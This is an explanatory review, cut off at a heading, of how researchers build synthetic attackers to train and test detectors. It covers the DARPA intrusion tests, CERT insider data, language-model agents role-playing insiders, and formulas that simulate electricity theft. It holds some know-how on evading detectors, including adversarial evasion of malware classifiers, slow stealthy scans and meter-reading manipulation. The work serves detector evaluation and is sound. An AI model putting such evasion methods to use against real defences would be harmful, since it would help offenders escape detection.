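# Simulating attacker goals when no real malicious data exist: how synthetic attackers are built and how far they can stand in for real ones

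## What a synthetic attacker is and why one is needed

In computer security and fraud control, a detector is a rule, a statistical model or a language model that scores activity and flags what looks malicious. Its developers need examples of malicious activity to train it and to measure how often it fails. For many offences they have few examples or none, so they decide what an offender would want, work out how someone with that aim would act, and produce the activity themselves. A synthetic attacker is malicious behaviour that researchers produce with a script, a formula, a trained model or role-play instead of recording it from a real offender. Researchers have used synthetic attackers to study dishonest employees, electricity theft, money laundering and, more recently, attacks on language models and misconduct by AI agents. Network security researchers adopted the method early and publicly,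 with a large shared test in 1998, and their work revealed many of the ways it can fail.

### Why real malicious data are missing

Data on real attacks are scarce even though networks are attacked all the time. O'Reilly's *Strategies to validate your security detections*, an article for practitioners, gives three reasons why people who build detectors lack such data. First, an attack may never touch the component under test. For example, a break-in through a web page is of little use to someone who wants to detect data leaving the network. Second, a real attack can leave as few as two entries in the relevant log, which is too few to measure anything against. Third, a company that has been broken into has no incentive to publish its raw logs.

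Other attacks go unnoticed. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, points out that nobody can be certain that recorded traffic is harmless, since it may contain undetected attacks. Even experts struggle to label it. A collection of real attacks therefore includes only those that somebody caught, and it probably overrepresents clumsy ones.

Confidentiality was the main obstacle in building the 1998 test. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes two plans that the team abandoned. The first was to record a working network during controlled attacks, which would have released private information and could have damaged the systems. The second was to clean recorded traffic and then insert attacks. This would have meant examining every email, file transfer and browsing session, and inserting the attacks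 might still have left traces. The team instead recreated both the users and the attackers on a private network.

Finally, some attacks have not happened yet. A new kind of system has no recorded offenders when it enters service. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, remark that if anyone could predict future attacks, there would be no need for intrusion detection. Developers usually test a detector instead on known attacks that they kept out of its training data.

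### The parts of an attacker profile

An attacker profile describes an attacker by goal, knowledge, abilities and patience. The goal is the outcome the attacker wants, such as a stolen file or a lower bill, rather than the method used to get it. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the target and its defences. Patience is the willingness to go slowly to avoid being noticed.

Security researchers write down much of this under the name of a threat model. Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, a study of malware detection, give a compact example. Their detector F reads a program as a list X of ones and zeros, each marking the presence or absence of a feature such as a call to a system function, and returns 1 for malware and 0 for a harmless program. The attacker starts with malware that F catches and looks for an altered version X′ that does the same work and gets through:

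chk(X) = chk(X′), F(X) = 1, F(X′) = 0

Here chk is a check of what the program does. Most of the attackers in the study have the detector's training data and know how it represents programs, but do not know its parameters. They train a substitute detector, find a program that fools it, and hope that the program fools the original too. A weaker attacker sees only the detector's answers and has to build the substitute from those. Both kinds of attacker have the same goal but differ in what they know. The formula describes evasion, which is a means to some further purpose, such as stealing passwords or encrypting a disk. It leaves that purpose unspecified within chk, but a test of a detector that watches behaviour would need to specify it.

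In the 1998 test, Lippmann and colleagues made roughly 10% of their probes (scans that look for weak points in a network) stealthy by running them slowly or in random order. Some tried one port, a numbered entry point on a machine, every two and a half minutes. The detectors still caught these slow scans, presumably because each covered many ports from a single address. The researchers did not include a very patient attacker, one who tries fewer than three ports from several addresses over a long period, so the result holds only for the degree of patience they chose.

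Attackers who exploit the same flaw with the same knowledge and skill can leave different traces if their goals differ. McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* gives the example of a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker send a program more input than it has set memory aside for. An attacker who wants access to the machine has to put working machine code into the excess input, and a detector can recognise the structure of that code. An attacker who only wants to stop others from using the service can send any filler, as long as there is enough of it, so a detector that looks for machine code would miss the attack.

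A goal narrows down what an attacker must do, sometimes a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. McHugh also observes that, in the 1998 test, attacks that shared the goal of disruption ranged from malformed packets that crash a machine to floods of mail, and had almost nothing in common from a detector's position.

### From a profile to recorded behaviour

Researchers have several ways to turn a profile into data. The oldest is a script, which fixes the actions and their order. One version is to run a ready-made attack tool against one's own network, but O'Reilly warns that a detector trained on the output may learn to recognise only the tool. Another way is to use a formula that changes the numbers in existing records as an attacker would have, for instance by scaling down a meter reading. Formulas can also add examples to a small set of known attacks. SMOTE does this by placing a new artificial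 attack at a random point on the line between a known attack and its nearest neighbour, which yields more examples but no new goals.

An optimised model replaces the fixed rule with a score that a program learns to raise. In a generative adversarial network, one model produces records while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and training continues until the second no longer can. With a language model, researchers describe the profile in ordinary words and have the model write the messages or choose the actions. For human role-play, companies hire red teams, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission and an assigned motive, such as copying data out. O'Reilly rates their work as the best approximation to real attacks, but it is expensive and typically happens once a quarter, and someone must then spend a great deal of time matching the team's notes to the log entries.

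Terminology varies between fields. Goldschmidt and Chudá call traffic "synthetic" only when a model generates it without any network, and they call a staged attack on a laboratory network "emulated". The term "synthetic attacker" covers both, because a researcher chose the attacker's goal in each case.

### Measuring a detector

A detector's detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity it flags. The chance that an alarm is correct depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all activity that is malicious.

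Suppose a company records 100,000 sessions, of which 10 are attacks, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 9 of the 10 attacks and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless sessions. Fewer than one in a hundred of these roughly 1,009 alarms are correct. The false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be correct.

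Two common summary measures are AUROC and the F1 score. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless item, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It ignores the base rate, so the detector in the example could have an AUROC of about 0.95. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. For this detector it is about 0.02. If the researchers had tested the same detector on equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions, 99% of its alarms would have been correct and its F1 score would have been 0.94. Whoever invents the attackers also chooses how many there are, which largely determines the F1 score. The mix of goals among the attackers similarly affects the overall detection rate.

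### The DARPA evaluations and their critics

DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, funded the first large shared test of intrusion detectors, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1998 and again in 1999. According to Lippmann and colleagues, the laboratory simulated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Programs imitated secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing and editing files, and a handful of machines simulated thousands. Over nine weeks, the researchers launched more than 300 attacks amid this traffic, most of them automated. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of data with the attacks marked, then searched two further weeks of unmarked data for attacks.

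The laboratory sorted the attacks by the attacker's goal. The best system found about 97% of the probes, at roughly eight false alarms a day. The best detection rate was 65% for attacks meant to disrupt a service, and 60% to 70% for those in which an ordinary user seizes full control of a machine. Every system found less than 35% of the attacks in which an outsider gained remote access, which were among the most damaging. Lippmann and colleagues attribute these differences largely to the fact that the new probes resembled the old ones, while the new remote attacks used services and mechanisms that the training data did not contain.

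The evaluators also accounted for the base rate. They assumed an analyst could tolerate ten false alarms a day, which, with about 66,000 normal sessions a day, allows a false-positive rate of only roughly 0.015%. But the figure is meaningful outside the laboratory only if the simulated users set off false alarms as often as real users do, and the criticism began with doubts about that.

In 2000 McHugh objected that the laboratory had claimed its background traffic resembled that of real bases without publishing the statistics behind the claim. It had also apparently never checked whether detectors raise similar false alarms on both. Real traffic is full of malformed but innocent packets, and he found no sign that the simulation included them. The volume also seemed too low. He estimated a few tens of kilobits per second for a base with hundreds of workstations, compared with about 500 for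 a university building with a hundred. The mix of attacks was unrealistic too, since only 64 of the 311 attacks were probes, which were by far the most common kind in practice. McHugh's answer to whether these flaws mattered was "Perhaps and perhaps not", and he left it to the experimenters to show that they did not.

Mahoney and Chan tested this on the 1999 data. They wrote a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It read a single byte of each packet that opened a connection, noted which values occurred in the training weeks, and raised an alarm at any new value. When set to read the third byte of the sender's address, it found 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the official 1999 evaluation had found between 40% and 55%. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in an equal number of hours of traffic from a real university server, the same detector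 found no attacks.

The explanation was artefacts, traces of how the data were made that let a detector separate attacks from normal traffic without recognising an attack. The simulated training traffic contained only 29 remote addresses, compared with the 24,924 that had connected to the university server, so any attacker from a new address stood out. Hostile packets also tended to have a time-to-live value (a counter that drops by one at each router) one lower than that of background packets. Mahoney and Chan believed this was because the laboratory used separate physical machines for attacks and for normal users.

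They then tested five serious detectors, including four of their own, and judged whether the feature behind each detection had any plausible connection to the attack. The table gives the results for their own four detectors at a limit of 100 false alarms.

| Detector | Attacks found in simulated traffic | Of these, plausible | Attacks found in mixed traffic | Of these, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
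| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

Every detector lost more than half of its detections, and those that remained made more sense. The exact size of the loss is less reliable, because the real traffic came from one server and contained some real attacks, which could have masked simulated ones, and because Mahoney and Chan called their test of plausibility somewhat subjective. They thought that the laboratory had simulated most of the attacks correctly and that the problem came mainly from the artificial users and from how users and attackers were combined. They recommended keeping the synthetic attacks and placing them in real traffic. This requires real traffic that researchers are allowed to use, and it does not address adaptive attackers, who change their behaviour in response to the defence.

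### How researchers build such datasets now

Researchers still usually simulate traffic in a laboratory. Of the 89 datasets published up to 2023 that Goldschmidt and Chudá examined, 17% use only real recordings for their harmless traffic and 71% use only emulation. Real attack traffic is about as scarce. Roughly a fifth of the datasets in their table list any, and they count live malware running in a sandbox as real. Some dataset makers script their simulated users from behavioural profiles, as Lincoln Laboratory did. Others use traffic generators, whose monotonous output makes attacks easier to spot and so makes detectors look better than they are. A few employ people, and several recent datasets use professional red teams for the attacks. But human attackers do not guarantee variety. In a dataset from a university wargaming course, more than 99.99% of the malicious traffic is reconnaissance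 and discovery.

Papers at the leading security conferences have mostly stopped using the 1998 and 1999 data. In 45 such papers from 2020 to 2023, Goldschmidt and Chudá found only four uses of the two best-known datasets derived from it. But the problems persist in newer datasets. Researchers found simulation artefacts in UNSW-NB15, a popular dataset from 2015. Others showed that many of the denial-of-service attacks in public datasets would not have disrupted anything, so the attacker's behaviour does not serve its stated goal. CIC-IDS2017, the most popular public dataset in those 45 papers, had duplicated packets and wrong labels. Corrected versions exist, but most of the papers that used it relied on the original.

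## Dishonest employees: from scripted scenarios to role-play by language models

A malicious insider is an employee, former employee or trusted partner who abuses legitimate access to an organisation's systems, for example to steal designs, commit fraud or sabotage a network. Most of what insiders do, such as opening files and sending email, is also part of their job, so a detector has to track changes in one person's habits over weeks or months. Records of these habits are harder to obtain than network traffic, because an employer would have to monitor its staff closely, find an offender among them, and give the logs to outsiders.

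Most researchers use the CERT (Computer Emergency Response Team) dataset instead. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University produced it with the company ExactData for a DARPA programme on detecting insiders.

### Building the CERT data

Glasser and Lindauer (2013) explain in *Bridging the Gap* how they made the data, which imitate the logs that monitoring software would collect from every workstation in a large organisation over 500 days. Lincoln Laboratory had sent real traffic across a private network, but Glasser and Lindauer's generator simulates even the monitoring software and writes the log entries directly, so no computer ever copied the files or sent the emails in the logs.

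The generator starts with a graph of which staff report to whom, share projects and are friends. A second graph assigns them computers, removable drives, files and printers. Each employee receives fixed personality scores and a level of job satisfaction that can change. From these details, a behaviour model determines when people log on and which devices they use, and a communications model determines who emails whom. Glasser and Lindauer generated the text of emails and web pages by treating Wikipedia articles as topics and drawing words at random from the topics that interested each employee. They later drew whole sentences instead, because the research teams needed grammatical text.

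They then linked the variables. For example, layoffs among an employee's colleagues lower that employee's job satisfaction, which makes the employee less punctual. Some of these links rest on published studies of personality and misconduct at work. Glasser and Lindauer describe others as plausible theories that nobody had validated.

Glasser and Lindauer added the malicious scenarios last, writing them with counter-intelligence experts and extending the generator by hand for each one. In their example, an employee whose group has lost many members to layoffs becomes angry and uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain. In the data, the former colleagues disappear from the company directory, the employee's logon times become less regular, and the uploads appear in the web log. The generator writes these entries in the same format as everyone else's and keeps a separate record of which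 ones are malicious.

In this example, the attacker's goal determines only the last trace. The irregular hours come from an assumption about how employees motivated by anger behave, so a detector that learns to flag lateness relies on that assumption.

### The scenarios and their goals

Release 6.2 of the dataset has five scenarios. The descriptions in the table come from *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026), a review of research on the data. The goals listed are stated or implied in those descriptions.

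| Scenario | What the insider does | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logs in after hours, uses removable drives, uploads data to WikiLeaks, then leaves | Expose the employer's data |
| 2 | Browses job sites, approaches competitors, copies data to a thumb drive | Take data to a new employer |
| 3 | As a system administrator, records a supervisor's keystrokes to steal a password, then sends an alarming mass email | Cause disruption |
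| 4 | Logs into another person's machine, searches for files and emails them home over three months | Obtain files, for an unstated purpose |
| 5 | After layoffs, uploads documents to Dropbox | Personal gain |

In four of the five scenarios, the insider takes data out of the organisation. Real cases are more varied. The CERT Guide to Insider Threat's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure* describes a collection of more than 700 incidents that ended in a conviction in a US court, and they include sabotage, theft of intellectual property, espionage and fraud. None of the five scenarios involves fraud. A detector that finds all five CERT insiders could therefore miss a clerk who approves payments to a friend's company during office hours, inside the payment system, without using a thumb drive or uploading anything.

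The number of insiders varies greatly between releases. Release 4.2 has 70 among 1,000 users because its makers deliberately included many instances of each scenario written by then. Release 6.2 has 5 among 4,000 users, one for each scenario.

### What its makers mean by realism

Glasser and Lindauer argue that synthetic data are realistic only in the respects that somebody specified, built in and tested. What to specify depends on the system that will use the data. In their example, invented census forms for testing handwriting recognition can contain nonsense answers as long as the characters are in the right places, but forms for testing software that checks answers against each other need answers that make sense together.

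Research on insiders lacks such a fixed system, since its purpose is to find out what a detector should look for. Glasser and Lindauer illustrate the difficulty with two hypotheses. The first is that a detector finds the 0.1% of users who use removable drives most often, and the second is that those users are more likely to be malicious. Synthetic data can confirm only the first, because the data's creators decided how drive use and malice are connected. At best, a test shows that a detector finds insiders among their colleagues when both behave as the creators imagined.

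They also report where the data fell short:

- The choices of parameter values were largely ad hoc, because the team had no comparable real data. The main exception was behaviour around decoy files, which came from a published user study.
- The friendship network followed three statistical laws of real social networks, but only in isolation. The pattern disappeared once they added reporting lines and projects.
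- The text was too poor for the more sophisticated analyses that the research teams wanted to run.
- The logs were far cleaner than the real data to which the programme later turned. The team had inserted inconsistencies on purpose, but in the wrong places.
- There were few truly different threats, since each one had to be written and programmed separately.

The research teams' experience confirmed this. They could use the data to check that their systems ran and did what they were designed to do, but not to learn how insiders behave. Glasser and Lindauer recommend basing normal activity on real measurements and malicious activity on the logs of real insiders. They add that such logs are rare or non-existent, and that synthetic threats in realistic background data would still have some value. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues soon tried a version of this in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in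 Real Host-Monitored User Data* (2014), inserting fictional insiders with invented goals and methods into the records of real users. Mahoney and Chan had recommended the same approach for network attacks.

### A decade of scores

Jurišić and Tomičić examined 131 studies, published between 2013 and 2025, that applied machine learning to the CERT data. Nearly half used release 4.2, and fewer than a quarter used 6.2. They argue that this has created a "performance bubble", in which F1 scores from 4.2, the easier release, overstate how well the methods would work in a company.

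The base rate of insiders alone has a large effect on the F1 score. A detector that catches 90% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of other users would score about 0.89 on release 4.2 and 0.18 on release 6.2. But Jurišić and Tomičić do not compare the published scores on the two releases, so their review does not show how much scores have been inflated in practice.

Apart from its base rate, release 4.2 is easy because its 70 insiders follow a handful of scripts. Training a detector on some of them therefore exposes it to every goal in the test. Some researchers generate extra insiders with SMOTE or a generative adversarial network, but these add no new goals. Several studies also use the dataset's personality scores to raise suspicion of some employees. The generator bases employees' behaviour on those scores, and few employers would have anything similar for their staff.

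Switching to release 6.2 would give a more realistic base rate, but its insiders are just as scripted. It also has only five of them, one per scenario, so missing one lowers the detection rate by 20 percentage points. A researcher cannot tell from that one miss whether the detector is bad at finding a particular goal or failed by chance.

Jurišić and Tomičić found no consistency in how researchers split the data into training and test sets, or in how much of the normal activity they kept. They consider it nearly impossible to say which method is best. They also found that researchers rarely report how long a detector takes to notice an insider, or how many alerts an analyst must read to find one. The delay is especially important in scenario 4, where the insider emails files home for three months. A detector that finds this insider on the last day gets full credit, even though the employer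 has already lost the files.

### People in assigned roles

Another way to avoid scripts is to ask people to misbehave. *TWOS* (2017) describes a competition between six teams of four students, who played the staff of rival companies for five days while software recorded their keyboard, mouse, file and program activity. The organisers rewarded both normal and malicious behaviour, and held separate sessions for masqueraders, who use someone else's account, and traitors, who abuse their own. A 2018 follow-up, *The Wolf of SUTD (TWOS)*, by Harilal, Toffalini and colleagues, sets out open research questions and other uses for the recordings.

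The students received a role and an incentive but chose many of their own actions, which gives the data a variety that scripts lack. But they were playing for points, with no career to lose and no grievance built up over years. The game lasted five days, too short to include an insider as patient as the one in CERT's scenario 4. With 24 players, the habits of masqueraders are also difficult to separate from those of a few individuals.

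The *System for Prediction and Early Detection of Insider Attacks (SPEDIA) Dataset* (2025) comes from a 30-day exercise in which participants with technical backgrounds carried out insider attacks based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A behavioural model supplied the normal activity, and the makers added events derived from the CERT data. If people produce all the attacks and a program produces the normal work, a detector can do well by telling people from programs. The Lincoln Laboratory tests carried a similar risk because their attacks and normal traffic came from different machines.

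### Language models as staff and insiders

Language models can provide variety with less effort. In the simplest approach, a model writes log entries on request. Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to produce 385 entries, four of which showed signs of an insider. They then asked the same model and GPT-4o to find those four. Both found all four in each of three runs, but Sonnet wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless entries and GPT-4o about 44%. With only four entries to find, the perfect score is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 40%. The entries are also unconnected events, such as an attempt to open a command shell from an unapproved application, so they don't show an insider pursuing a goal over several days.

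*Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to act out a whole organisation. The program starts with a description of the organisation's purpose, software and staff, which the user supplies or a model writes. It creates at least two agents for each employee. One plans the work, and the other does it with a command line, a web browser and file tools. Each employee has a role, a personality, a set of permissions and an isolated software environment that stands in for an office computer. A sample profile describes a calm 38-year-old lead programmer who likes strategy board games and tends to work until about eight in the evening.

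Each simulated day, the agents write a schedule and start following it. They hold meetings, email each other, and revise the rest of the day after a conversation. An agent playing an insider also receives an attack objective. The program finds a good time for the attack in this agent's schedule and adds it there, and the agent carries out its ordinary duties before and after. Because the program sets the time of each attack, it can label the resulting log entries automatically.

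Yu and colleagues chose 15 attacks, using an existing classification of insider threats and databases of data breaches and criminal cases. They wrote the attack specifications by hand.

| Type of insider | Goals, with number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Traitor | Theft of intellectual property (3), sabotage (3) |
| Masquerader | Fraud (2), theft of intellectual property (2) |
| Unintentional user | Data leak (1), theft of intellectual property (1) |
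| Miscellaneous | Data exfiltration (2), data exfiltration and system takeover (1) |

This range is wider than CERT's and includes fraud. Three attacks combine several methods and follow cases documented by the US Department of Justice. However, the classification uses "goal" to mean both what a user intends and, for unintentional users, the consequence of their actions. For example, a careless employee's mistake may let someone else steal a design, even though the employee did not want the theft.

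The simulation covered one month at three organisations with 20 employees each. One was developing a shooting game, another was designing an investment fund, and the third, a medical institution, was collecting health records and studying influenza trends. The results depended on which language model played the staff. In the technology company, employees run by DeepSeek V3 finished work at 22:47 on average, compared with 19:48 for GPT-4o and 19:01 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Yu and colleagues attribute the late finishes to loops in which the agents kept revising documents without agreeing on them. Working late is also among the signs of an insider in CERT's scenario 1. A detector trained on the DeepSeek company would therefore learn to treat late work as normal because of a fault in the language model.

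### What the expert ratings measure

To test whether their logs were realistic, Yu and colleagues asked five security experts to rate 100 entries each from Chimera, CERT and TWOS on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the entries came from attacks. Chimera scored 4.20, TWOS 4.25 and CERT 1.78, and the experts agreed closely. Yu and colleagues conclude that Chimera is about as authentic as TWOS, which they call a real-world dataset.

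TWOS contains recordings of students acting as insiders in a game, so the ratings compare one kind of role-play with another. None of the entries came from a known offender.

The experts' main objection to CERT was its meaningless text. One email in the comparison is a jumble of sentences about a ballet, which is unsurprising because the generator draws sentences from Wikipedia. The objection is fair, but Yu and colleagues' own detectors work from daily totals of each employee's activity, so the meaningless text matters little to how well they would transfer to a real company.

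The experts' overall ratings conflict with Yu and colleagues' own measurements of when activity occurs. Yu and colleagues found that activity in TWOS continues around the clock, unlike in a normal office, while CERT's daily pattern looks normal. The experts rated whether timestamps and event frequency fit a typical workday, according to the published questionnaire, *Human Study Materials*, yet TWOS received the highest average and CERT the lowest. The published averages combine all the questions, so the experts may have marked TWOS down on this one. But anyone who relied on the overall score would choose TWOS, despite its less realistic hours.

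An expert who reads only 100 entries also can't notice problems of scale. Yu and colleagues count 0.2 billion logons in their dataset. Even if all three language models simulated all three organisations, that would be more than 37,000 logons per employee per day. Presumably the figure counts something other than people logging on.

The questionnaire scores attack logs on whether their entries show coherent intent and progression. Language models are good at producing coherent accounts. But a real insider who wants to stay hidden would try to leave entries that show no intent, and if the insider succeeded, the real log would score poorly.

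### What a lower detection score measures

Yu and colleagues also argue that Chimera is more challenging than CERT. Their abstract gives an average F1 score of 0.83 on Chimera and 0.99 on CERT, and later work has repeated these figures. The detailed results do not match them. Yu and colleagues tested a support vector machine (SVM), a convolutional network (CNN), a graph network (GCN) and DS-IID, a neural network designed for insider detection, with these F1 scores:

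| Detector | Technology | Finance | Medical | CERT 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.744 | 0.691 | 0.717 | 0.907 |
| CNN | 0.808 | 0.809 | 0.817 | 0.924 |
| GCN | 0.699 | 0.707 | 0.702 | 0.935 |
| DS-IID | 0.823 | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.955 |

The averages are 0.76 for Chimera and 0.93 for CERT. Both are lower than the figures in the abstract, but the gap between them is about the same.

Yu and colleagues do not report results for each of the 15 attacks, so we can't tell from their study whether fraud is harder to detect than sabotage. They compare organisations and conclude that insiders are better hidden in the financial firm, but the evidence is thin. The average F1 score is 0.75 for finance, 0.76 for medicine and 0.77 for technology. Each row of the data covers one employee on one day, so a 20-person firm yields about 600 rows in a month. A tenth of them went into the test set, and one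 more missed insider-day among those 60 rows could change the F1 score by more than the differences between the firms.

The test sets also contain far too many attacks. When Yu and colleagues trained the SVM, CNN and GCN on CERT and tested them on Chimera, all three flagged every row and 30% of the alarms were correct, so 30% of the rows were malicious. For CERT, the accuracy, detection rate and share of correct alarms together imply that between about a third and two thirds of the test rows were malicious, depending on the detector. CERT release 6.2 itself has 5 insiders among 4,000 users. Yu and colleagues write that they kept the original proportions, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Since the F1 score generally rises with the share of attacks, a difference in that share between the test sets may account for part of CERT's advantage.

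Even a reliable gap could have several explanations. Chimera's insiders may be more subtle, its simulated staff may behave erratically, its small organisations may provide too little training data, or some of its labels may be misleading. Gemini's agents failed 22.5% of their simple tasks at the first attempt, mostly because they misused their tools. If an agent fails at an attack in the same way, the program may still label the harmless result as malicious, and a detector that correctly ignores it would be marked as missing an attack. Such labelling errors would make the dataset harder without making its insiders more lifelike.

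The transfer tests have a similar weakness. CERT-trained detectors failed on Chimera, from which Yu and colleagues infer that synthetic training data are inadequate for realistic settings. But Chimera is also synthetic, and detectors failed to transfer even between its organisations. The CNN's F1 score fell from 0.82 in the medical institution to 0.25 when the model was transferred to the technology company. Transfer from Chimera to CERT worked well only for DS-IID, which scored between 0.74 and 0.80, while the other three detectors scored between 0.32 and 0.64. These failures show that the datasets differ, but only a comparison with real insiders could show which is more realistic.

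### OrgForge-IT and the innocent account holder

Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, objects to letting language models determine what happens in a simulated company, because their accounts can conflict. One model might write a chat that places an incident at three in the morning, while another writes a report that places it at nine. In OrgForge-IT, a conventional program sets every fact and records who did what. Language models only turn those facts into messages and other text, and cannot change them.

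The test data cover 51 days and contain 2,904 records, 106 of them malicious. The simulation has three insiders. Jordan is negligent and leaves a password or access key in shared code. Tasha is disgruntled. She writes passive-aggressive messages, works at odd hours and reads other departments' tickets. Jax is malicious. He emails data to a personal address, gathers files for removal and tricks a colleague by phone, while keeping his messages deliberately neutral. The three differ more in intention and care than in goal. Jordan has no harmful goal, Tasha has no assigned outcome to achieve, and the simulation includes no fraud or sabotage.

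Flynt tested ten language models as detectors. Each model first read the records in seven-day windows and picked out employees who showed at least two suspicious signs. It then read everything about those employees and judged each one innocent, suspicious or a likely threat. All ten models judged Tasha and Jax correctly. The strong and weak models differed in how they judged Chris, the colleague Jax telephoned.

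Minutes after the call, someone logged into Chris's account from a home internet address, using an unfamiliar device and a different method of confirming identity. Chris was working normally that day on his usual devices. Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 inferred that the second session belonged to an intruder and cleared him. The other eight models connected the login to Jax's call but still judged Chris suspicious or a likely threat. This single error is why the two strongest models had an F1 score of 1.0 and the rest had 0.8.

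The scoring makes some of these errors look worse than they are. DeepSeek v3.2 correctly described Chris as a victim of social engineering but labelled him suspicious. The three available verdicts did not include "victim", and a security team would have to investigate Chris's account in any case. Mistral Large and GLM-5 made a more serious mistake by listing the trick among Chris's own behaviours.

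Flynt also reports results for each behaviour. All ten models detected the odd hours, the emails to a personal address, the gathering of files and the telephone trick. Eight detected the drift in tone of both insiders, while GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder missed Jax's deliberate neutrality. No model received credit for detecting that Tasha read other departments' tickets or that Jax copied an unusual number of code repositories. The simulation triggers behaviours at random, so it is unclear whether these two went undetected or never occurred.

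Some of the attacks were easier to detect because the logs explicitly linked their steps. Jax gathers files in three stages on different days, which should defeat a detector that examines one week at a time. But the record of the last stage includes a field with the day on which the first stage began. The record of the login to Chris's account has a similar field that links it to the telephone call. Real logs would contain neither field, so the perfect results on these two scenarios are weak evidence that the models could have found the connections without them.

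The scores also leave out Jordan, because one exposed password counts as only one sign and the main procedure requires two. Flynt includes a separate scan for such cases but excludes it from the ranking. If Jordan counted as a missed insider, the best F1 score would fall from 1.0 to 0.8. Flynt concludes that different kinds of insider need different thresholds.

The models differed more in their false alarms than in their verdicts on the insiders. Before any insider became active, most of the models flagged one of 48 innocent employees, while Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39 and still reached the same final F1 score as seven other models. All of these results come from one simulated company with one telephone trick. Flynt ran the two strongest models twice on the same data and got the same outcome, but did not test whether they would clear a different victim in another company. One available scenario,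 in which an attacker first makes harmless contact and returns days later, did not occur in the test.

Flynt counts it as a strength that OrgForge-IT's records can never contradict each other. But Glasser and Lindauer found that the real data in their programme were much less consistent than anything they had generated, partly because monitoring software makes mistakes. In a real company, two records that disagree may point to an intruder in someone's account or to a faulty sensor, and testing a detector only on OrgForge-IT doesn't show whether it can tell the two apart.

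## Electricity theft: attackers written as six formulas

Electricity thieves have a simpler goal than dishonest employees, which is to pay less for the power they use. Collier and Guha (2025), in *Lightweight LSTM Model for Energy Theft Detection via Input Data Reduction*, write that some thieves tap the supply line before it reaches the meter, while others tamper with the meter so that it reports too little. Either way, the theft changes the readings that a smart meter sends the supplier every hour or half-hour, so a researcher can create a synthetic thief by altering an honest customer's readings.

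Electricity suppliers can provide few real examples of theft. *Deep Recurrent Electricity Theft Detection in AMI Networks with Random Tuning* (Nabil, Ismail and colleagues, 2018) points out that a customer's history contains no examples of theft if the customer was always honest, and no labelled examples if nobody noticed the theft. Most suppliers also keep consumption data private, according to *Electricity Theft Detection with self-attention* (Finardi, Campiotti and colleagues, 2020).

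### The formulas and the bill

In 2016 Jokar, Arianpoo and Leung proposed six formulas that alter honest meter readings to simulate theft. Many researchers have since adopted them, and *Smart Grid Security* (2024) describes them as "remarkably well accepted in the literature". The honest readings usually come from an Irish trial in 2009 and 2010, which recorded the electricity use of about 5,000 homes and businesses every half-hour.

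Researchers assume these customers were honest. Li, Yang and Sun (2020), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI*, infer it from the customers' agreement to have a smart meter and join the trial. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024, first published in 2018), in *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection*, infer it from the surveys the customers completed. The assumption is plausible, since a thief has little reason to volunteer for a metering study, but neither group reports any inspection of the meters.

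An invented day of six periods illustrates how each formula changes a bill. A household uses 1, 1, 2, 4, 3 and 1 kWh. Electricity costs 0.30 per kWh in periods four and five and 0.10 in the others, so the bill without theft is 7 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.10 = 2.60. In the table, x is the true reading and m is the day's average, here 2 kWh. The two random formulas use the multipliers 0.5, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4.

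| Transformation | Reported reading | Result in the example | Total (kWh) | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest) | x | 1, 1, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 12 | 2.60 |
| Fixed reduction | x times one fraction, here 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2, 1.5, 0.5 | 6 | 1.30 |
| Random reduction | x times a new random fraction each period | 0.5, 0.2, 1.4, 1.2, 1.8, 0.4 | 5.5 | 1.15 |
| Zero readings for a period | 0 in a chosen interval, otherwise x | 1, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 | 5 | 0.50 |
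| Average | m in every period | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 2.00 |
| Random share of the average | m times a new random fraction each period | 1, 0.4, 1.4, 0.6, 1.2, 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.90 |
| Reversed day | the day's readings in reverse order | 1, 3, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 12 | 1.80 |

These names describe what the formulas do, because the numbering and labels differ between papers. Zero readings are the third formula in Nabil and colleagues' list and the second in *Smart Grid Security*. In another study, "fixed reduction" means subtracting a fixed amount.

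The average and the reversed day leave total reported consumption at 12 kWh, so a detector that uses only totals misses both. They save money by moving reported consumption out of the expensive periods, so they would save nothing if electricity cost the same all day.

The formula for the reversed day contains no price, so reversing the readings does not guarantee a saving. If the expensive periods in the example were three and four, reversal would only swap the readings of 2 and 4 kWh, and the bill would stay the same. A household that runs most of its appliances at night, when power is cheap, could end up paying more. A dataset made by reversing every customer's day may therefore include thefts that gain the thief nothing.

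### What a pooled score can hide

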